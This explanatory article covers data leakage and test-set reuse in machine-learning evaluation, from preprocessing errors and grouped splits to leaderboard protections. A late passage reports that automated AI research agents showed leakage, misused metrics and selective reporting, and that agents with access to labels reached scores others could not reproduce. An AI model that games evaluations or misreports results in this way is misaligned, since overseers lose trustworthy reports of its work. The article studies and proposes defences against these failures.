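Subtracting the mean is the simplest case. Suppose a feature has variance v and the analyst computes its mean from all N cases, including the held-out ones. Each case pulls the mean slightly towards itself, so its centred value has variance v(1 − 1/N). A new case has no influence on the mean, so its centred value has variance v(1 + 1/N). The held-out cases therefore vary slightly less around the mean than new cases will. The two variances differ by 4% with 50 cases and by 0.02% with 10,000, so the usual view is nearly right for this step.

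Preprocessing the full data set before cross-validation can bias the error estimate even when the preprocessing ignores the labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* explicitly allows an analyst to keep the 1,000 features with the highest variance before cross-validating, because the filter doesn't use the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) dispute this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. They studied variance filters, the merging of rare categories, and rescaling before a penalised regression. All three could bias the cross-validated error, and for the variance filter the bias could be large. The bias could be in either direction, depending on the distribution of the data, the model, and the sizes of the training and validation sets.

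A leak can also make a score too low. A variance filter applied to all the data tends to keep features in which some held-out cases have extreme values. A linear model's predictions are least reliable at extreme values, because any error in a coefficient is multiplied by the value of the feature. The held-out cases can therefore be harder to predict than new ones.

Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers published in the journal *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation for predictive models. Seven of them had first run a step of this kind on all the data. It is unknown how much this changed their results, and Moscovich and Rosset call for research on the practical effects, particularly for small samples with many features. In an earlier study of gene data, Hornung and others (2015) found that using all the samples to compress many genes into a few combined features made the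 estimated errors too small, but that a standard normalisation procedure caused no substantial bias.

Filling in missing values is more dangerous, because some programs predict the missing value from every other column, including the label. Suppose half the patients lack a blood test, and a program fills each gap with the average for the patient's class, 5.0 for the healthy and 9.0 for the sick. A decision tree learns that exactly 5.0 means healthy. If the real measurements give 70% accuracy, the tree will be right on 70% of the measured half and all of the filled half, or 85% overall. A new patient's class is unknown, so nobody can tell which average to fill in for a missing test. If the analyst fills the gaps before separating the test set, the cross-validation score and the test score will both be too high.

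### Copies on both sides of the split

When one class is rare, analysts often oversample it, which means copying its cases until the classes are equally common. If they copy before splitting the data, copies of the same case can be in both the training data and the test data.

In a well-known example from research on preterm birth, many studies reported near-perfect predictions from a public database of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), in *Overly optimistic prediction results on imbalanced data*, traced such results to oversampling before the split, and reproduced them to show the effect. They found pitfalls in 21 of the 24 studies they reviewed, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of reviews that found such errors.

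To see how strong the leak can be, suppose the recordings contained no information about preterm birth. The analyst copies the 38 preterm recordings until there are 262, matching the number of term recordings, and runs ten-fold cross-validation with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Each preterm recording appears about seven times, so one in the held-out fold almost always has an identical copy in the other nine folds, and the classifier labels it correctly. For a held-out term recording, the training data contain about 236 other term recordings and 38 distinct preterm ones, so its nearest neighbour is a term recording 86% of the time. The cross-validated accuracy is about 93%.

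On new recordings, the classifier would correctly identify about 13% of preterm births and 87% of term births, for an average of 50%. Some programs oversample by creating artificial cases that lie between real ones instead of exact copies, which leaks less information but in the same way. If the analyst first sets aside a test set, then oversamples the remaining cases before dividing them into folds, the cross-validated score is still inflated, but the test score is sound.

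Data sets can contain duplicates without any oversampling, for instance when a researcher merges two collections that share a source. If a share d of the test cases have copies in the training set, and the model remembers every copy and is otherwise right with probability a, its score is d + (1 − d)a. With 10% duplicates, a model that is 80% accurate on unseen cases scores 82%. Duplicates that are present from the start raise the cross-validated and the test score alike. They are harmless only if new cases will repeat old ones equally often, as some spam does. (Several recordings of one person cause a related problem, which belongs with the question of whether new cases come from new people.)

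### Features that give the answer away

Splitting the data first doesn't help when a feature contains the label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study whose features for predicting high blood pressure included the use of blood pressure drugs.

Suppose that 100 of 200 patients have high blood pressure, and 80 of those 100 have been diagnosed and take drugs for it. A model that predicts high blood pressure only from whether a patient takes these drugs is right about those 80 and the 100 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 90%. But the model is meant to find undiagnosed patients, and it will miss all of them because none take the drugs.

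Both scores are 90% no matter how carefully the analyst splits the data, because the feature is equally informative in every part of it. Only knowledge of the subject can expose the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan give no general rule for deciding which features are legitimate, and ask researchers to use domain expertise to justify the ones they use. For each feature, the analyst can ask whether its value would exist in the same form when the model has to predict.

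### How much does a leak change the score?

The same mistake can badly distort the results of one study and barely affect those of another. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced leaks into models that predict a person's age, attention problems or reasoning score from the connections between brain regions. They used four data sets and measured performance mainly by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

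In one of the data sets, using all participants to choose the connections raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. For age, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. This makes sense because many connections change with age, so selecting them using only the training participants would find mostly the same ones. The connections held almost no information about attention problems that the model could use, so the selection picked up chance correlations instead.

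Having copies of the same participants in both the training and test data also strongly inflated the results. Most of the other leaks had little effect, but the score fell when the influence of variables such as age and sex was removed from all the data before splitting, rather than within the training part. Leaks did more damage in small samples. But an analyst can't know that a particular leak had little effect without running the correct analysis and comparing the results.

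### How common is leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that documented errors in scientific papers using machine learning. They found 22, from 17 fields, and leakage was among the errors in every one. The reviews covered 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring the model on its own training data |
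| Preparing training and test data together | Oversampling before the split |
| Choosing features on training and test data together | Selecting genes on all samples |
| Duplicates | The same case in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Blood pressure drugs as a sign of high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later data than the test data |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
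| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan note that earlier work did not count sampling bias, the last type, as leakage. In the autism example, no information passed from the test set to the training set. The test is too easy because it leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Ambroise and McLachlan found the same effect in the colon data, where the labels of six samples were in doubt. When they deleted those samples, the apparent bias from gene selection almost vanished. They thought this unsurprising, since a rule tested only on easy samples will have an error near zero anyway.

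Princeton's running list, last updated in May 2024, has grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The list includes only reviews that found problems, so the total can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers. For another 79, the only listed problem is a lack of separate test data, which many people would call overfitting rather than leakage. The share of affected papers also varies widely between reviews, from 156 of 171 in the legal review to 18 of 122 in a review of brain imaging.

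But the count could also be far too low. Kapoor and Narayanan describe theirs as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, and some errors can be found only in the code and data.

### Predicting civil wars

To find out how much such errors matter, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on civil war. Political scientists use features such as national income, poverty and type of government to predict where war will break out. Several papers had reported that flexible methods such as random forests did far better than logistic regression, which the field had used for decades.

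A systematic search found 124 papers. Twelve of them predicted civil war, used a train–test split, and published complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed the complex methods were superior. All four were published in leading journals.

One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two had incorrectly reused a data set with values already filled in, and the fourth had used proxies for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in the area under the ROC curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

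The leaks also raised logistic regression's scores, but the flexible models gained more because they can fit spurious patterns more easily. A leak can therefore change which method ranks first, much as the tuning shortcut studied by Cawley and Talbot did. Selective publication may also help explain why the four errors coincided with the four striking claims. A spectacular result produced by a leak helps a paper get into a leading journal, whereas researchers are more likely to look for a bug when a leak lowers the score.

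Even if the data had been handled correctly, some comparisons between models would have been inconclusive. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without giving a significance test or margin of error. In one of the nine, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The paper's preferred model had an area under the curve of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over the others was not significant.

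### The correct order of steps

Moscovich and Rosset recommend treating preparation as an inseparable part of the learning algorithm. For the 250 cases in the running example, the whole analysis goes like this:

1. Remove duplicates, and any feature that wouldn't be available at the time of prediction.
2. Set 50 cases aside as the test set.
3. Divide the other 200 into five folds of 40.
4. Set one fold aside. On the remaining 160 cases, compute the means and the values for filling gaps, choose the features, oversample if necessary, and fit the model.
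5. Apply the same means, filled-in values and choice of features to the 40 cases set aside. Don't recompute anything, and don't oversample these cases. Score the model on them.
6. Do the same for the other folds and average the scores.
7. Repeat everything in step 4 on all 200 training cases, and score the resulting model once on the 50 test cases.

The model may use different features in each fold. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that with thousands of genes, the sets selected in different folds will often have only a few genes in common. The cross-validated score then measures how well the procedure for choosing genes and fitting a model performs, as it does with nested tuning, rather than how well any particular list of genes performs.

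Doing all this by hand is error-prone. Most modern software lets the analyst combine the steps in a single object, which scikit-learn calls a pipeline. Cross-validating the pipeline automatically refits every step on only the training cases in each fold. Some older tools make it easier to preprocess the data before splitting it, which is the wrong order. The user guide of LIBSVM, a widely used program for support vector machines, recommends scaling the whole data set before cross-validation, and its command-line tools offer no easy way to compute the scaling from the training part alone.

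A pipeline repeats only the steps inside it. Data often reach the analyst after somebody else has scaled them, filled the gaps or removed outliers, and the original values may no longer exist. A pipeline also can't detect a feature that reveals the answer, or repeat a choice the analyst made by looking at a plot. Hiding the test set from the analyst keeps it from influencing such choices, but can't undo earlier processing.

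### What can outsiders detect?

Readers can notice some leaks from the paper alone. The methods section may state that the researchers selected features before splitting the data, or the list of features may include an obvious substitute for the outcome. An implausibly high score is also a reason to look closer. But Princeton University reports that none of the civil war errors could have been caught by reading the papers. A sentence such as "we imputed missing values and used ten-fold cross-validation" could describe imputation done correctly after splitting the data or incorrectly before. Readers also need the data to find duplicates and the code to find a bug that scores the wrong cases.

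Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions to argue that the test data did not influence training at any step, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population the paper makes claims about. They tried the sheets on the four civil war papers and found that the questions would have exposed each leak.

That was a favourable trial, since they already knew what was wrong. Researchers who don't realise that they have leaked data may fill in the sheet incorrectly, which could give reviewers false confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and add that nobody can verify the answers without the code, the data and the computing environment. Still, reviewers can challenge a specific false statement more easily than an omission.

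In 2024, they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a broader checklist whose 32 questions also cover a study's goals, data quality, choice of metrics, uncertainty and reproducibility. It has the same weakness, because researchers who use it answer the questions about their own work.

Prediction contests avoid much of the problem by giving an impartial organiser control of the test labels, but in most scientific studies the researchers have all the data from the start. Companies can try a model on a small scale to see whether it stays accurate, though Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this option suits products better than scientific claims.

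Access to code matters more when AI agents run the experiments and write the papers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind for leakage, badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics and selective reporting, and found several failures of varying severity. They recommend that journals require the code and the logs of the whole process, because examining these revealed such failures far more reliably than reading the finished paper. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these failures may not be typical of current agents, but a finished paper still leaves out most of what its author did.

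Hambardzumyan and colleagues hid the labels from the agent, as a contest organiser does, which blocks the most direct route for leakage. If an agent has had access to the labels, a practical test for leakage is to have a fresh agent try to reproduce the result without them, as Bertran and colleagues did. The fresh agent should reproduce a real improvement, apart from some random variation, but will not reproduce a score that came from the validation labels.

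## What if new cases come from other people, places or times?

A random split makes the test cases as similar to the training cases as the data allow, so the test is fair only if future cases will be equally similar. Suppose a clinic records 40 people ten times each, and 20 of the people have Parkinson's disease. The recordings contain no trace of the disease, but each person's voice is easy to tell from the others. An analyst shuffles the 400 recordings, sets 80 aside as a test set and fits a one-nearest-neighbour classifier to the rest.

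Almost every test recording comes from a person who also has recordings in the training set, with the same diagnosis. The classifier copies the label of one of those recordings, so accuracy is about 100% on the test set and, for the same reason, in cross-validation with random folds. The classifier would be right half the time for people who aren't in the data.

This leak affects both scores, so the analyst can't detect it by comparing them. But if the analyst sets aside all the recordings of eight people for testing and still makes random folds from the other 32 people's recordings, cross-validation gives 100% and the test set about 50%.

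Repeated recordings of the same person also make the usual margin of error too narrow. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the 95% margin is 3.5 points with 400 independent cases. With m recordings per person, and a correlation r between the errors on any two of them, the margin should be √(1 + (m − 1)r) times as wide. If the 400 cases are ten recordings from each of 40 people and r is 0.3, the margin grows to 6.7 points. If the model is always right or always wrong about all ten recordings of a person, it grows to 11.1 points, the same as for 40 independent cases.

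### Splits that imitate the intended use

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises analysts to decide first what will be new when the model is used, then split the data by that unit.

| What will be new | How to split |
|---|---|
| A later recording of a known person | Train on each person's earlier recordings, test on later ones |
| A person | Keep all of a person's recordings on the same side |
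| A period | Train on earlier cases, test on later ones |
| A hospital or region | Keep all cases from the same place on the same side |

These rules apply to both folds and a single test set. In grouped cross-validation, the analyst assigns people to folds instead of individual recordings. The extreme version leaves out one person at a time, whereas ordinary leave-one-out removes one recording and keeps that person's other recordings in the training data. Paired data, such as scans of a patient's left and right eyes, should also stay together. If the analyst tunes hyperparameters, the inner folds should usually keep people together too. Otherwise the tuning will favour settings that help the model identify people.

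Splitting by time takes more care, because the training data must come before the test data. With data from 2021 to 2025, the analyst can train on the first three years and test on 2024, then train on the first four and test on 2025. Random folds would let the model learn from 2025 data before predicting 2024. Some labels are also available only after a delay. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days can't have learned from anyone discharged in the past 30 days, so the analyst should leave a 30-day gap between the training and test periods.

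If a model needs to work on new patients in a new hospital next year, the analyst can restrict the test set to later patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Each extra condition makes the score more relevant but less precise, because it leaves fewer cases for training or testing.

### Records or people?

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) brought this problem to the attention of researchers who diagnose disease with phones and wearable sensors. Its example has two healthy people who always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease who always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person supplies ten records and the analyst splits them at random, a model can be right every time, because it can learn that 0.4 metres per second means healthy when nobody else walks at that speed. If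 the analyst instead tests the model on people left out of training, accuracy is roughly 50% by the paper's estimate, because one healthy person walks more slowly than one of the patients.

They then measured the effect on real data from 30 people who had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up or down stairs. A random forest had to identify the activity in each of 10,299 records, which each summarised 2.56 seconds of movement. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2%, however many people or folds they used. When they kept all of each person's records in the same fold, the error was 27% for two people and two folds, 9% for 30 people and two folds, and about 7% for 30 people and 30 folds.

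In simulated data, where the true error on new people could be measured, splitting by person gave an estimate close to that error, while splitting by record gave a much lower one. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from four to 32, because people are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from such devices, and 28 of them (45%) had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in papers that split by person. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups of papers covered different diseases and used different sensors. The two groups were cited about equally often.

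Max Little, who had reviewed the paper for the journal, disagreed with its main recommendation. The journal published the objections in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, together with comments by a second reviewer and a reply from Saeb's team. Little's case has three parts:

1. Records from one person can resemble each other without depending on each other. If every record, old or new, comes from a person picked at random from the same group, all the records are independent draws from one source, and a random split is valid. A split by person is not, because it puts differently distributed data on the two sides.
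2. Removing a person from the training data may remove part of the pattern the model needs. The higher error under subject-wise splitting could therefore come from underfitting, which means that the model has learned too little.
3. Models can exploit other differences between patients and healthy people. If all the healthy people are younger, a model can detect age instead of disease, and keeping people whole doesn't prevent this.

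The first argument is correct for a model that will be applied only to the people in the data. A diagnostic model is for other people, whose recordings will differ from the training data in the way Little describes, so the model has to handle that mismatch. Varoquaux, the second reviewer, explains that an analyst predicting for new patients needs the average error over people in general, which requires keeping each person's recordings entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If the goal is to predict a known patient's future, the analyst needs the error given that patient's past, so the patient should appear in both.

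The activity data provide a check on the second argument. Underfitting probably explains much of the 27% error, since each of those models learned from only one person. But with 30 folds, each model learned from 29 people, nearly as many as a final model trained on all 30, and the error was still more than three times the 2% from random splitting.

The third argument is right, and Saeb's team agreed that splitting by person is not strict enough. They added that developers have usually seen all the subjects while making choices about the model. But they stood by their advice on diagnosis and implied that start-ups ignoring it would do badly. As Little suggests, analysts can try both splits and treat a large difference as a sign that the model may be identifying people. This comparison is useful whichever score they report.

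Some researchers still split data by record rather than by participant. Two of the studies covered by *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) pooled all participants' daily observations and divided them at random, and a third didn't report whether it kept each participant's data on one side of the split.

### When the clinic gives the diagnosis away

A recent study of Parkinson's disease found the kind of problem Little had warned about. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, used data on how 133 people walked across a pressure-sensitive mat at three sites. All 49 people from one site were patients, and all 49 from another were healthy controls. Only the third site, in Seattle, had both, with 16 patients and 19 controls.

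Anyone who knows the site can therefore guess the diagnosis. Calling everyone at the first site a patient and everyone else healthy would correctly classify 117 of the 133 people (88%). Sifat and colleagues kept each person's data on one side of every split and tuned their models with nested cross-validation. They measured performance with the c statistic, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Information used | People tested | c statistic |
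|---|---|---|
| Site only | All three sites | 0.955 |
| Age and sex | All three sites | 0.755 |
| 159 measurements of gait | All three sites | 0.882 |
| 159 measurements of gait | Seattle, trained in Seattle | 0.668 |
| 159 measurements of gait | Seattle, trained at the other two sites | 0.576 |

The gait measurements added nothing to a model that already had site, age and sex. They also predicted which site a person came from among people with the same diagnosis, so the model could have used them to identify the site. With only 35 people, the study can't show that gait is useless for diagnosis; the 95% interval for the 0.668 runs from 0.477 to 0.836. Without the Seattle data, nobody could have separated the disease from the site. Sifat and colleagues recommend counting the cases of each class at each site before fitting any model, then testing a model that uses only the site.

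### The same dispute over maps

Researchers who map forests or soils measure some places and predict the rest from satellite images and climate data. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so nearby measurements can reveal the value at a test location, much as earlier recordings reveal a patient's diagnosis.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested this with an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They used a random forest with nine satellite and 27 environmental variables to predict the weight of living trees in squares one kilometre wide. They measured accuracy by R², here the squared correlation between predicted and measured values. R² was 0.53 in ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, but fell to 0.14 when they grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 kilometres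 across and left out one cluster at a time.

They also tested the model on single squares after deleting all training data within a given distance of each one. R² was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the original at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables also predicted a square's location to within about 25 kilometres, which suggests that the original model had mostly used them as a proxy for location.

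Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing forest map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 samples of 500 squares under each of three sampling schemes, fitted a random forest to each sample, and compared several estimates of each model's error.

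When samples were spread over the whole area, random folds estimated the error almost correctly, while both spatial methods from the African study overestimated it. When samples were clustered, random folds underestimated the error, and the spatial methods still overestimated it. Only a separate random sample of the map gave unbiased estimates in every case. Wadoux and colleagues point out that such a sample works even if test squares lie next to training squares, because the average error over a map includes places close to the measurements.

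The two teams were estimating different quantities. Wadoux and colleagues wanted the average error over every square of a map, whereas leaving out whole clusters estimates the error far from any measurement, which matters for predictions in an unsampled region. Suppose a land-cover map is right for 90% of squares near a sampled plot and 60% of squares far from one. If 40% of its squares are near a plot, the map's overall accuracy is 72%. If the plots are clustered, random folds will give an estimate of about 90% and spatial folds about 60%.

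The African plots were also clustered, with large unsampled areas between them, so 0.53 was probably too high even as an average for the map. The Amazon experiment shows that 0.14 may be too low, but it doesn't justify 0.53.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose a compromise in which the analyst measures how far the squares of the map are from the nearest sampled plot, then chooses folds that put test plots about as far from the training plots. In their extension of the Amazon simulation, one such method, which Linnenbrink helped develop, gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples. When the model had to predict for an entirely new region, this method and the other forms of cross-validation all underestimated the error, because no way of dividing the old data could reproduce the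 new conditions.

### From one schizophrenia trial to another

Differences between clinical trials can be just as hard to imitate. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) studied 1,513 patients with four-week results from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used 217 facts recorded at the start, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whose symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They reported balanced accuracy (0.50 for guessing), which is the average of the accuracy on patients who went into remission and the accuracy on those who didn't.

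| Patients used for testing | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 |
| Other patients in the same trial, by cross-validation | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another gave a result significantly better than chance. The problem affected similar trials as well as trials of different age groups. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials, or the trials may not have collected the right information or enough of it. Outcomes may also depend on details of recruitment and treatment that are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on that trial can't learn their effects.

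Selection bias may also have widened the gap, because the 0.60 is the cross-validated score of the best of 400 penalty settings.

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results in new trials to the number of predictors. This study used 18 trials and only 33 predictors, and split the patients at random regardless of trial. The same kind of penalised regression scored 0.58 on average. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered the score to 0.54, the same as the earlier team found across trials. Poor results in new trials therefore don't prove that the trials differ. But too many predictors should also lower the score within a trial, so this can't by itself explain the fall from 0.60 to 0.54.

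Their best model, which combined five methods, scored 0.63 on held-out patients from the 18 trials and 0.68 on three entirely new trials. The new trials had no placebo group and lost fewer patients, so they may have been easier to predict. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), models of remission after three months had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% in cross-validation and a similar 64% to 66% when models trained on one of two patient groups were tested on the other. "Illusory" is therefore too strong a word for schizophrenia prediction in general, although none of these scores is high.

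### How much does accuracy fall elsewhere?

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a different source. In recent medical studies, results range from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers prediction tools sold by Epic, whose software many hospitals use for patient records. For a model that identifies patients near the end of life, Epic had reported a c statistic of 0.89, while three outside studies with 217,885 patients gave 0.76 on average. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the figures were 0.77 and 0.61. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that the c statistic often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside data, but only a third of the studies had tested their models on such data.

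In *When Validation Fails* (2025), a blood pressure model's R² fell from 0.214 in one hospital database to −0.115 in another. A negative R² here means the model did worse than always predicting the average. Both databases had the features the model used, with identical definitions, so missing measurements can't explain the failure.

*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026) describes a model that predicts death among 1,782 patients at four hospitals. The model's c statistic was 0.769 on its training data and 0.753 when each hospital was left out in turn. All four hospitals are in one city, so this is a milder test than applying the model in another country.

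Part of a fall in accuracy may come from a different mix of patients. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 80% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of its positive results are correct. In a hospital where one patient in ten is sick, the model still identifies sick and healthy people at the same rates, but its accuracy is 81%, and only 33% of its positive results are correct.

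An analyst who knows how the new patients differ can adjust the estimate by giving more weight to test cases that resemble them. This weighting can't correct for a change in how the measurements relate to outcomes. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a gap remained at one of five hospitals even after the researchers matched its patients to those at the other four. They suspect that patients at that hospital had different outcomes from patients elsewhere with the same measurements.

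### What a test set from the same source can show

If a hospital develops a model for its own future patients, it may not need data from anywhere else. A test set of later patients, none of whom appear in the training data, closely matches the intended use. Data from another hospital would be less relevant, and a poor result there would be no reason for the first hospital to reject the model.

If a model will be used at new hospitals, a team with data from several hospitals can leave out one at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. This shows how much accuracy varies among hospitals like those in the collection, but not the effect of anything they all share, such as a brand of scanner, a national screening programme or the year of data collection. A larger test set from the same hospitals doesn't show those effects either, because it only makes the estimate for those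 hospitals more precise.

External validation can reveal such effects, but a single outside hospital is only one example. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of five points. Testing it on 10,000 patients at one outside hospital would measure its accuracy there to within about 0.7 points. Its accuracy at the next hospital could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and about one time in 20 the difference would exceed 14. Such variation is common. In the outside studies of Epic's end-of-life model, differences between the studies accounted for 97% of the variation in the results, and chance accounted for the rest. A hospital that buys such a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients, even if other hospitals have already tested it on theirs.

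## Does a test set stay honest once it is reused or published?

A hospital that tests a purchased model on its own patients gets a fair estimate the first time. If the supplier revises the model in response to the score and the hospital retests it on the same patients, the second estimate is less trustworthy. Researchers do this on a far larger scale with benchmarks, which are shared test sets that thousands of people may use for years. Publishing a test set causes a further problem, because a language model may be trained on the questions and answers.

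### A thousand models fixed in advance

Suppose somebody fixes k models before scoring any of them, then scores them all on the same n test cases. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit on how wrong the scores can be:

1. For a single model, the chance that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
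2. The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large.
3. Setting 2k exp(−2ε²n) equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With δ at 5%, the largest error to expect among all the scores is as follows, in points:

| Models scored | 400 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 3.0 |

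The figures for one model are wider than the margins given earlier because the inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size. The limit on the error covers every model at once, including the one with the best score. With 10,000 cases, scoring a thousand models instead of one raises that limit by less than one percentage point.

### What changes when the scores come back

The limit no longer applies once earlier scores influence later models, which is called adaptive reuse. An extreme example needs no model at all. Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

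1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question, and submit them all. Most will score within a point of 50%.
2. Flip every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that a sheet with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%. The average is now 50.4%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets, and submit the result.

On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 16. The majority is therefore right on about 60% of the questions, although the method has no skill and would get 50% on new questions. The same method gives about 53% with 100 sheets and 79% with 10,000.

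The original 1,000 sheets' scores stay within the 2.3-point limit, and the luckiest sheet scores about 51.6%. The final sheet's score is ten points too high because the sheet was built using the other sheets' scores. With this kind of feedback, the possible error grows roughly like √(k/n), compared with only √((ln k)/n) for fixed models.

An analyst can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-toss label. Their analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest features into a simple classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set and about 50% on fresh data.

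Checking each feature on the holdout set makes the final score unreliable, even though it looks like a precaution. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation wouldn't fix this if the analyst used the same data to check the features and then to score the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely, but has to ask the program about the holdout set:

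1. The analyst submits a model, and the program scores it on both sets.
2. The program compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as four points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that this score is about right.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout score with a little noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
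5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. The noise makes each answer depend so little on any single holdout case that the analyst can't exploit chance patterns in the sample. The analyst can safely ask an enormous number of questions, as long as few of the models are overfitted.

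In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the features were weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than most analysts have. The theorem requires about seven million holdout cases to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The experiment used 10,000 cases, with settings that the proof doesn't cover.

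### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, where participants submit only a list of predictions and the organiser has no training score to compare it with. For each submission, the organiser does the following:

1. Score the submission on the test set.
2. If it beats the participant's best published score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
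3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a margin of one point, a participant can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions they make. From each of the other submissions, they learn only that it was not clearly better. This limits how many different models the feedback could lead to, as it did for the AI agents that learned only whether they had beaten their previous best.

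The Ladder also defeats the coin-toss trick. Of 1,000 random sheets, only about seven will beat all the sheets before them, even if no minimum margin is required, so the cheat gets about seven useful scores instead of 1,000. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of such an attack, the remaining error was no larger than the luckiest random sheet would produce on its own.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so they also give a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When they tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the method does little harm, but the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

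A participant can get around the Ladder by using several accounts, because each account has its own record of best scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant. Under either version, even honest participants can't see whether a change made their model slightly better or worse.

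### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle, the most widely used platform for prediction contests, has a simpler safeguard. It releases the test cases without their labels and secretly divides them into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all of them. During the contest, a leaderboard shows their scores on the public part, which therefore serves as validation data. Scores on the private part, which serves as a held-out test set, determine the winners at the end. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit.

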